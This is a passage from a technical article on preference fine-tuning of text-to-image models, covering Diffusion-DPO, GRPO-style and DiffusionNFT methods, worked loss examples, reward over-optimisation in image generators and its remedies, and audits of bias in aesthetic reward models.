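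Following the reward model's gradient improves images quickly, but it exploits the reward model's mistakes just as quickly. Clark and colleagues saw images improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Their model also added rich detail to images when the prompts called for a plain style. The reward must also be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the pixels must change the score smoothly, so a count of objects or an exact match of lettering can't be used without a smooth substitute. Memory remains a limit for larger models, and *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes using the full chain as prohibitive at scale.

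### Training on pairs with no reward model: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which came from language models in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

p(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) × e^(r(c, x)/λ) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the factor that rescales the probabilities. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(c, x) = λ × log[ p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + λ × log Z(c)

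So any policy implies a reward: an output's reward is high if the policy makes it more often than the reference model does. Z(c) is impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(c) cancels. Write w for the preferred output, l for the rejected one, and s(z) for 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss for one pair is then

−log s( λ × log[ p(w) / p_ref(w) ] − λ × log[ p(l) / p_ref(l) ] )

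At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose λ is 1 and training makes the preferred output 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected output half as likely. The difference between the logarithms of the two ratios is then log 3, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 75%, and the loss falls to 0.29.

For images the formula runs into the old obstacle, since p(w) for a finished picture is intractable. Diffusion-DPO works around it in stages. According to Liu and colleagues, it states the objective over the whole denoising path instead of the finished picture. Running the policy to get such paths would be slow, so it substitutes the forward process, which mixes noise into the finished picture. A standard inequality then allows training on one random noise level at a time. At a single level, a higher probability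 amounts to a smaller error in predicting the noise, and the loss becomes

−log s( −k × [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

where e_w is the policy's squared error on the preferred picture, e_w,ref is the reference model's error on the same noisy picture, e_l and e_l,ref are the same for the rejected picture, and k combines λ with some constants. Let k be 10 and all errors start at 0.20. If the policy's error falls to 0.18 on the preferred picture and rises to 0.25 on the rejected one, the bracket is −0.07 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40.

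A weakness of this loss is that it can be just as low when the model has become worse on both pictures. If the error rises to 0.23 on the preferred picture and to 0.30 on the rejected one, the bracket is again −0.07 and the loss is again 0.40. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) is a variant with a safeguard against this. Another variant, D3PO, takes its noisy pictures from the model's own denoising, which matches how the model will run but requires more computation.

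In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) used Diffusion-DPO to fine-tune SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on the later Pick-a-Pic release. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original for 70% of the prompts in PartiPrompts, a public test set, and for about 65% of the HPS v2 prompts. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO also raised SDXL's ImageReward score, an automatic measure, from 0.67 to 0.96 on the HPS v2 prompts, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 0.70.

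Diffusion-DPO doesn't generate images during training, which saves compute and makes it easy to run. But it learns from a fixed set of images, often made by other models. As the model being trained improves, its mistakes look less like those in the set, and no one has labelled the new ones. A developer can fix this by generating new pairs of images with the current model and having people label them, though this takes more human work.

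### Comparing images within a group: Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

The methods described so far date from 2023, and most of their experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion that newer models have since surpassed in quality. DDPO and DPOK are now used mainly as baselines and as the foundation of newer methods. Developers still use Diffusion-DPO and the reward-gradient methods, but much of the newer work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also borrowed from language models.

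GRPO generates several images for the same prompt and judges each against the others. An image's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224:

| Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

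The update is then close to DDPO's, with the advantage in place of the raw reward. At every denoising step of the fourth image, training makes the move that the sampler took more likely. For the first image it makes those moves less likely, with equal force. Each step contributes

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the same ratio of new to old step probabilities that DDPO uses. With ε = 0.2, making a step of the fourth image 20% likelier raises its contribution from 1.34 to 1.61. Making it 50% likelier also gives 1.61, so the update gains nothing by going further.

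Comparing images within a group removes differences between prompts. The images from an easy prompt no longer all get positive advantages, and the developer needs no second network to predict each prompt's expected score. But dividing by the group's spread can magnify tiny differences in reward. Rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give exactly the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards with much larger gaps, although the tiny gaps may be only error in the reward model. Ban and colleagues subtract the group's mean but divide by the spread of the whole batch. If that spread is 0.224, the best of those four images gets an advantage of only 0.013.

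Flow models need one more change before GRPO can work. Their usual sampler is deterministic: once the program has drawn the starting noise, every later step follows with certainty. A certain step has no bell curve, so there is no probability to raise or lower, and ρ has no meaning. The model also tries no alternatives along the way from which it could learn. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one. With t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (picture), v for the velocity, and Δ for the step size, one step is

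new x = x − Δ × [ v + (σ² / 2t) × n ] + σ × √Δ × z

Here n = x + (1 − t) × v is the network's implied estimate of the noise in the picture, z is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much randomness to add. The term with n removes a little extra old noise, and the last term adds new noise. These effects balance, so with small steps the random sampler produces the same overall range of pictures as the original. Setting σ to zero gives back the deterministic sampler.

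For example, take a pixel of 0.6 at t = 0.5, with v = 0.4, Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The deterministic step always gives 0.56. In the random version, n is 0.8, and the new value is drawn from a bell curve centred at 0.54 with a width of 0.16. The step now has a probability, which training can change by moving the centre. But users usually get images from the deterministic sampler, which is not the one used in training. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) studies this kind of mismatch.

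In its main experiment, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. To save time, it trained on images made in 10 steps and used 40 steps for the final ones. These rewards are based on facts about an image, so the results show that the optimiser works but are weaker evidence about taste. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applied a similar method to diffusion and flow models, including FLUX, and to video. It starts all the images in a group from the same noise, which made reward hacking less likely in its experiments, and leaves out the KL penalty because removing it made little difference there.

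Every round still requires groups of new images, and the program must store their intermediate pictures. The criticism by Yan and colleagues applies too, because all the steps in generating an image share one advantage.

### Training on the forward process: DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the model without step probabilities. It adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and uses the reward to decide whether the model should learn to reproduce or avoid each image.

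Let v_old be the velocity that the model predicted at the start of the round, v the velocity it predicts now, and v_target the true direction from picture to noise. The method forms two blends:

v⁺ = (1 − β) × v_old + β × v

v⁻ = (1 + β) × v_old − β × v

and minimises

w × ‖v⁺ − v_target‖² + (1 − w) × ‖v⁻ − v_target‖²

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the image's reward. If w is 1, only the first term counts, and the model moves towards the image as in normal training. If w is 0, only the second term counts, and training brings v⁻ closer to the target. This moves v away from the target, because v enters v⁻ with a minus sign. At the start of a round, the pull towards the image is proportional to 2w − 1, so an image with w = 0.5 has no effect.

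Ban and colleagues turn an advantage into a weight by dividing it by 5, limiting the result to between −1 and 1, then halving it and adding 0.5. The four advantages above become weights of 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.63. The pull is thus proportional to the advantage, as in GRPO, but acts through the ordinary training loss.

This approach works with any sampler, including fast deterministic ones, so a flow model doesn't need added randomness. The program stores only finished images. Zheng and colleagues reported that the method was up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. In their tests, it reached a GenEval score of 98% after about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 95%.

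Ban and colleagues provided better evidence on preferences in 2026, when they used DiffusionNFT to fine-tune two strong open models. In each round they generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts, using 10 denoising steps and a quarter of the final number of pixels. In blind votes on the Arena site, the Elo rating of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model, rose from 1133 to 1202. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of the votes. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to about 1224, a gain not much larger than the 13-point margin of error on the second rating.

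The optimiser alone did not produce those gains. When the same team trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT using only their preference reward, an AI judge preferred the result to the original 51% of the time. Adding rewards for following the prompt raised that figure to 64%. The multi-reward recipe published with DiffusionNFT scored 29%. With current methods, the choice of reward seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

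### What developers disclose

Reports on commercial image models often name their methods but give few of the details needed to reproduce them. In its *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance describes replacing a CLIP-based reward model with a vision-language model and using the probability that it answers "yes" as the reward. ByteDance enlarged the new reward model from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. It has not released the image generator's weights, so outsiders cannot compare versions of the generator with and without this training.

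Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages of preference training after supervised fine-tuning. The team used DPO for most of the training, because it takes little compute at scale, and then a smaller round of GRPO for refinement. To make the DPO pairs, annotators picked the best and worst of several images for the same prompt. The later report on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL includes blind human ratings from before and after training.

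Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists a longer training sequence: supervised fine-tuning, DPO to reduce distorted shapes, a variant of GRPO called MixGRPO, a reward-gradient method called SRPO, and an in-house method for matching the model's images to a set of high-reward ones. So reward-gradient methods remained in use after 2023. Black Forest Labs' 2025 report on FLUX.1 Kontext explains the flow training and how the company made the model faster, but has no comparable account of preference training.

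Most of these reports leave out how many judgements went into the preference stage, who made them, and how much each method added, so a reader cannot judge that stage. A list of four or five methods in a row does not show that all of them were necessary. Ban and colleagues, who work for the company behind Arena and not for a developer of these models, disclose much more, including the training settings and tests that remove one part at a time, but they ran each experiment only once.

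### Choosing a method

The amount of feedback matters for any method that relies on a reward model. Ban and colleagues repeated their training with reward models that had learned from different numbers of votes. An AI judge preferred the tuned generator to the original 54% of the time with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, 61% with 500,000 and 64% with the full set of over 5 million. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The generator itself needed few prompts. With PickScore as the preference reward, training on 1,000 prompts gave a win rate of 62%, and training on 10,000 gave 63%.

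| Method | Data needed | Cost | Stability | Exposure to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK | Prompts and any numerical reward | High: many new images, slow learning | Noisy updates; clipping and a KL penalty help | Moderate, and rises with long training |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Prompts and a differentiable reward | Few images, but much memory if the gradient goes far back | Gradients can explode; images can collapse into one | Highest: training follows the reward model's errors directly |
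| Diffusion-DPO | Preference pairs | Low: no new images | Simple to run, but can get worse at both pictures in a pair | No reward model to exploit, but can still over-optimise |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Prompts and any numerical reward | High: groups of new images with their intermediate steps | Steadier than DDPO; tiny reward gaps can become large updates | High over long runs |
| DiffusionNFT | Prompts and any numerical reward | Medium: groups of new images, but any sampler and no stored steps | Good in published runs, which are few | High with a preference reward alone |

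The entries on stability and reward hacking are judgements based on how the methods work and on separate experiments that used different generators, rewards and judges. A team with preference pairs but little computing power can start with Diffusion-DPO. A team with a reward model it trusts, or with rewards based on factual checks, would gain more from DiffusionNFT or a group-relative method, because these keep training the model on its own new images. Reward gradients suit short runs in which someone checks the images often.

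## Detecting and limiting reward over-optimisation in image models

A developer can often see over-optimisation in an image generator's pictures before measuring it, and the faults vary with the reward.

Training an image generator on rewards that predict human taste tends to produce saturated colour and one recurring style, but rewards that check facts about an image can damage its quality more. When Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a generator only on GenEval's object checks in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, it often drew the requested objects correctly but left out the background. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with a reward for legible lettering. When asked for a storefront with a word on it, the generator produced a noisy image with a blurry background.

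Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of one of their fine-tuned models and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested, garbled writing, for example on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator. Other common signs of over-optimisation are duplicated limbs and much the same face, lighting or layout across different prompts.

None of these signs proves over-optimisation by itself. Generators produced malformed hands before anyone trained them on preferences, and some users request lurid colour. The developer needs to know whether a fault is more common than in the reference model.

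### Testing for it

Because the training reward keeps rising throughout, a developer has to track measures that the model was not trained on. For example, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on its CLIP score alone and tracked three other measures: ICT, which is about the match between text and image, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference. The table shows the change from the original model.

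| Training step | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The training seems to do almost no harm up to step 200, but by step 300 both preference measures have fallen. ICT does not reveal the problem because it measures much the same thing as the reward, so at least one of the extra measures should measure something different.

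Averages can also hide damage, since large gains on some images cancel losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore count the share of images that beat the baseline on every measure and the share that fall below it on every measure. With their own training method, 48% of images improved on two measures together, but only 17% improved on all four.

A practical test might go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts, including some that ask for dark, plain, cartoon or minimal pictures.
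2. At regular intervals, generate images from the policy and from the reference model, using the same prompts and the same starting noise.
3. Score both sets with several measures that played no part in training, and count the images that got worse.
4. Show people the pairs in random order, without saying which model made which, and ask which image they prefer.
5. Lay out the policy's images for many different prompts side by side and look for repetition.

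The last step is necessary because pairwise votes can miss a loss of variety. A glossy portrait may win its comparison even if the model now draws that same portrait for everyone. The number of votes also matters. With 100 independent votes, a win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 55% could easily be chance. With 400 votes, the standard error is 2.5 points.

### What each reward distorts

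Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive generator, for about 3,000 steps per run and tracked eight measures. One run used HPS as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, and a third used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

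Using HPS as the reward produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, while objects became less accurate. The measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of that run. The detector and ORM rewards produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, which scored lower for beauty and human preference. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained unrealistic. PickScore, which no run used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any of them.

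All four runs also produced images with broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these faults, the team collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one visibly flawed, for the same prompt. They checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half right when calculating accuracy.

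| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, a predictor of beauty ratings, tended to prefer the flawed image. The detector gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs but was right on 46 of the other 59. Ties are less harmful in training because they only fail to reward the removal of a flaw, while scoring the flawed image higher rewards adding one.

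ArtifactReward is the team's own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the answer as a reward:

reward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75. The researchers started with a simple question and refined it automatically, without retraining the vision-language model. The procedure collects the images the model misjudges, generates new wordings of the question, keeps the best and repeats. About 200 labelled images were enough. The resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic style. Its 80% accuracy may not carry over to generators with other kinds of flaws.

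Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the training. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. Consistency with the prompt counts for 70% of the overall score, realism for 20% and beauty for 10%.

| Training | Realism | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
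| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Training on HPS alone made this generator's images more attractive but worse overall. The same reward improved the 1-billion-parameter version, which started with much lower scores, on all three measures. A reward that improves a weak generator may therefore harm a better one. Using ArtifactReward made the images more realistic but lost some of the gain in attractiveness.

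### Loss of variety

A generator's images can also stay attractive but become less varied. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. To measure it on FLUX.1 Dev, they wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for specific faces, art styles, object layouts and tones, such as "dimly lit", and measured how widely the resulting images differed.

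The paper that introduced D²-Align compared it with other training methods, including Flow-GRPO, using HPS v2.1 as the reward. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Style coverage | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
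| D²-Align, HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO with HPS alone reached the highest reward but lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage. Adding CLIP as a second reward recovered much of the loss, but the model still covered a narrower range of styles than before training. In a blind test, 20 evaluators chose which of five models best showed the requested range of tones. They picked the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

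D²-Align corrects the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS v2.1 overrates glossy images, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such an image. Searching for the best word by hand would be slow, so they learn a correction as a list of numbers. HPS compares a list for the image with a list e for the prompt. The method replaces e with roughly

e + (2ω − 1) × b

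where b is the learned correction and ω, set to 1.5, controls its strength, so that e becomes about e + 2b. In the first stage, the generator stays frozen and training adjusts b to raise the scores of images from that generator. In the second, b stays frozen and the generator trains on the corrected reward.

The models in the last two rows of the table have the same HPS and GenEval scores, but D²-Align covers almost twice as much of the style range. Evaluators also chose it most often for tonal range, at 33.7%. Part of the benefit may come from a shorter training run, since its generator trained for 20 steps and the Flow-GRPO versions trained for 300. SRPO, another method that ran for 20 steps, also kept its variety. The step counts are not directly comparable, though, because the methods differ in how far one step moves a model.

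### Flattening the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels make a classifier mislabel it. A reward model may have similar weak points, where small changes raise the score a lot without improving the image. Methods that follow the reward's gradient are likely to find them.

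Their remedy is to score an image by the worst score in its neighbourhood:

flattened reward = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Checking every change is impossible, so the method takes one step of size ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose image A scores 5.0 but drops to 3.0 after that step, while image B scores 4.5 and drops to 4.3. The ordinary reward is higher for A, but the flattened reward is higher for B. The method also applies this idea to the generator's weights, so that a high score has to stay high after a small change in the model.

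When Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward fell as the reward became sharper, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and the two scores could all simply change as training goes on, so the correlations do not show that sharpness causes the decline.

The training results are more direct evidence. On one set of prompts, AlignProp alone raised the HPS score from 23.6 to 24.9, but PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2. With flattening, HPS rose to 32.0 and PickScore to 21.5. Flattening had a much smaller effect on ReFL, raising its PickScore from 22.0 to 22.1. The method requires extra gradient calculations and a reward that changes smoothly with pixel values. Most of the evidence comes from other reward models. Kim and Sim ran a human comparison, but it had only 17 evaluators, and they describe it as too small to be conclusive.

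### Combining rewards in the Arena study

Ban and colleagues trained strong current generators with several remedies at once and tested the results in public votes. Used alone, their preference reward, fitted to about 5 million Arena votes, barely helped FLUX.2-dev. The reward score kept rising, but the trained model's win rate against the original peaked at 51%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. With PickScore as the reward, the win rate peaked at 46%. Both trained models became steadily worse at following the prompt. A single preference score can still rise when this happens, because a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object.

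Preference training did more harm to Ideogram-4, which started with a higher Arena rating. The model won 27% of comparisons after fine-tuning with the Arena reward and 33% after fine-tuning with PickScore.

The first composed reward adds the checklist of requested content to the preference score. A generator can satisfy the checklist by cramming in extra objects. For example, given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a model trained on this reward put a solid wooden horse on the table. The team therefore added a second checklist, which penalises things the user did not want.

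Applying the second checklist to every prompt went too far and turned a harmless background flat white. A language model therefore classified the prompts by how much freedom they leave, as either strict ("Top down pixel trader space ship with no background") or open ("cat in red moccasins"). Using the second checklist only for strict prompts, about 31% of the total, raised the win rate from 60% to 64%. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

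Subtracting each reward's batch average and dividing by its batch standard deviation puts the rewards on a common scale and gives them equal weight.

Next, the team built detectors for garbled writing and unwanted photorealism to use as vetoes. The writing detector examines a single image. The photorealism detector compares the policy's image with the reference model's image for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from one image. It applies only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

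A detector that fires cancels any positive preference score and leaves a negative one alone:

new score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score on the common scale, and v is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. A score of +1.5 becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. The obvious alternative is to make passing the detector another reward. If half the images in a batch pass, the common scale gives +1 for passing and −1 for failing. Four images would then compare as follows:

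| Image | Preference score | Detector fires | With veto | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, garbled writing | +1.5 | Yes | 0 | +0.5 |
| Good, clean | +0.5 | No | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Dull, clean | −0.5 | No | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Dull, garbled writing | −0.5 | Yes | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The bonus raises the dull image to the level of the striking one just because the dull image has no garbled writing. A generator could get that bonus by leaving out signs, labels and books. The veto gives no extra reward for avoiding garbled writing. It is also mild, since even with its garbled writing, the striking image still ranks above the dull one.

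In training, vetoes gave a win rate of 63%, against 53% for bonuses. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rates were 57% and 42%. However, the model trained without detectors had reached 64%, so the vetoes did not improve the overall result. They led to more wins for clean lettering and following the prompt, but fewer for composition.

**Averaging two models.** The models with and without vetoes often failed on different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, one lost clearly to the original on 204 and the other on 234, and both lost on 92. The team averaged the two sets of LoRA weights, which takes no further training, and the combined model had a win rate of 66%. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave 64%.

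| FLUX.2-dev trained with the Arena reward | Wins, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 51% | 42% |
| With checklists | 64% | 56% |
| With checklists and detector bonuses | 53% | 47% |
| With checklists and vetoes | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the checklist and veto models | 66% | 57% |

In live blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points, 57 of them from the checklist model. The other 12, from the averaged model, are within the margin of error, so the human votes do not show whether vetoes and averaging helped.

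The choice of rewards mattered at least as much as the amount of preference data. With the checklists, a reward model trained on only 10,000 votes did slightly better (54%) than one trained on the full set of votes did without them (51%).

### When an AI judge both trains and grades

If the same AI model supplies the reward and grades the result, a high grade may only mean that the generator has learned to produce images that model scores highly. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots, and that a model and its evaluator can converge on the same errors as they adapt to each other.

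The Arena study has some overlap between the models used for training and those used for evaluation. Qwen3.6-27B answered the checklist questions and ran the detectors during training, and the team built the preference model from it, but it did not grade the final images. Gemini models wrote the checklists, selected the training prompts and decided where vetoes applied. Gemini 3.5 Flash then used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints and to grade it, which tends to inflate the result. The averaged model won 60% on 791 prompts from a public benchmark that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

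The second AI judge and the live votes are useful checks. For the averaged model, Gemini's 66% is higher than GPT-5.4's 57% and the roughly 60% implied by the human ratings. The three figures come from different prompts and procedures, but all favour the fine-tuned model. For preference training alone, the two AI judges disagreed about whether the Arena reward or PickScore gave the better model, so neither judge could safely replace people when two models are close.

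Hong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL for ArtifactReward and a different model, GPT-4o, to grade the WISE images. This is better than using one model for both, although two AI judges can miss the same flaws. Their benchmark results do not include blind human votes.

### What each remedy prevents and costs

A KL penalty is the usual first defence. Liang, Zhang and Yang found that it mainly delays over-optimisation. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but once they reached the same score as runs without it, the images had similar faults. This agrees with the earlier finding in language models that the penalty acts like stopping training early. He et al. add that the penalty also limits real improvements, because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is usually worse than the one the developer wants.

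GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, it computes

uncertainty = share of the batch beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on two other reward models

An image that beats 90% of its batch on legible lettering, but only 20% and 30% on the other two measures, has an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. GARDO penalises drift from the reference model only in the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty does not keep growing and there is no fixed limit on how far the model can drift over a long run.

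GARDO's two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, picked the clean image 42% and 68% of the time in the tests by Hong and colleagues. If all the reward models overrate an image with an extra arm, their scores will agree and the uncertainty will be low, because measures of disagreement can only find faults that at least one model detects.

Training on several rewards makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but slows progress on each. In experiments by Liang, Zhang and Yang, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.98 when trained on that reward alone and 0.92 when trained on three rewards. Adding HPS to GenEval restored the missing backgrounds, but the shortcuts came back with enough training, so the team still recommends early stopping.

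Early stopping depends on detecting the decline. Ba and colleagues automated this with a vision-language model that compares new images with examples of mild, early collapse. When it finds a match, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. They argue that recovery becomes difficult once the collapse is advanced.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
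|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Rapid drift from the original model | Slower learning; the same faults at the same reward |
| Early stopping | Damage after the peak | Regular independent tests; gives up any later gains |
| Several rewards | Gains on one quality at the expense of another | More computation and tuning; shared blind spots remain |
| Penalty on uncertain images | Exploits that other reward models score low | Extra reward models; misses errors they all make |
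| Corrected or flattened reward | A known bias in style, or fragile high scores | Access to the reward model's internals; little human evidence |
| Vetoes | Faults that someone has already identified | A detector for each fault; false alarms can cancel deserved rewards |

These remedies work at different points, so a team can combine them. A sensible start is to use checklists or another reward of a different kind, and to save a checkpoint and run an independent test at regular intervals. Vetoes make more sense after a first run, when people have looked through the failures and know which faults to detect. The final choice between the fine-tuned model and the original should rest on enough blind human votes to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

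## Checking whose taste an image model has learned

When a fine-tuned model wins 60% of blind votes, the other 40% go against it. Some of those votes are noise, but others come from people with different tastes, and preference training can make the images they prefer nearly disappear from the model's output.

### How a majority's taste becomes the default

Suppose raters compare two illustrations of the same scene, one in style A and one in style B, and 60% choose A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues present it, an image's score depends on the prompt and the image but not on the rater. The best fit therefore puts A ahead by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 for everybody. If the generator drew each style half the time before training, the price λ of the KL penalty determines the mix afterwards:

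| λ | Share of images in style A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

With λ = 1, the mix of generated images happens to match the raters' split. At lower values of λ, almost all the images match the taste of the majority, even a modest one. Because group-relative methods rescale the rewards within each group, they can treat a 60% majority the same as a 99% one.

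This is not an error in the reward model. When a generator has no information about the user, always drawing in style A pleases 60% of people, while a 60/40 mix of A and B gives people their preferred style only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But people who prefer B then have to ask for it, and sometimes they don't get it even when they ask.

### Whose ratings a beauty score contains

The raters may also differ from the people who will use the generator. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores an image's beauty from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. Papers often call it Aesthetic Score. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% came from a project in which 50 AI enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings, and 18 volunteers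 rated the remaining images. The contest photographs had about 200 votes each, but the predictor learned only the average vote, and the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

Taylor and colleagues then examined which images score at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Among about 1.2 billion captioned web images, captions mentioning women were more common above the cut-off than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached the cut-off. None came from the Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the one covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

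The museum results could also have an explanation other than culture, because the predictor seems to favour realistic, flat pictures over photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, and 60 of the 177 images were Japanese woodblock prints. The predictor shows a similar bias among paintings. It passed 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, but 1 of 762 by Picasso.

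This bias can enter a generator twice. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images that the predictor had selected, and developers can then use the predictor's score as a reward.

### Audits of reward models

Raters can also mistake an attractive face for a better image. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

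The same bias appears in reward models. The team edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and compared the strength of each edit with the score. For HPS v2.1, PickScore and HPSv3, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did, at 0.68, 0.64 and 0.52. For ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators put less weight on personal taste, the correlation was 0.30. Edits can also change image quality, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in unedited photographs, at 0.35.

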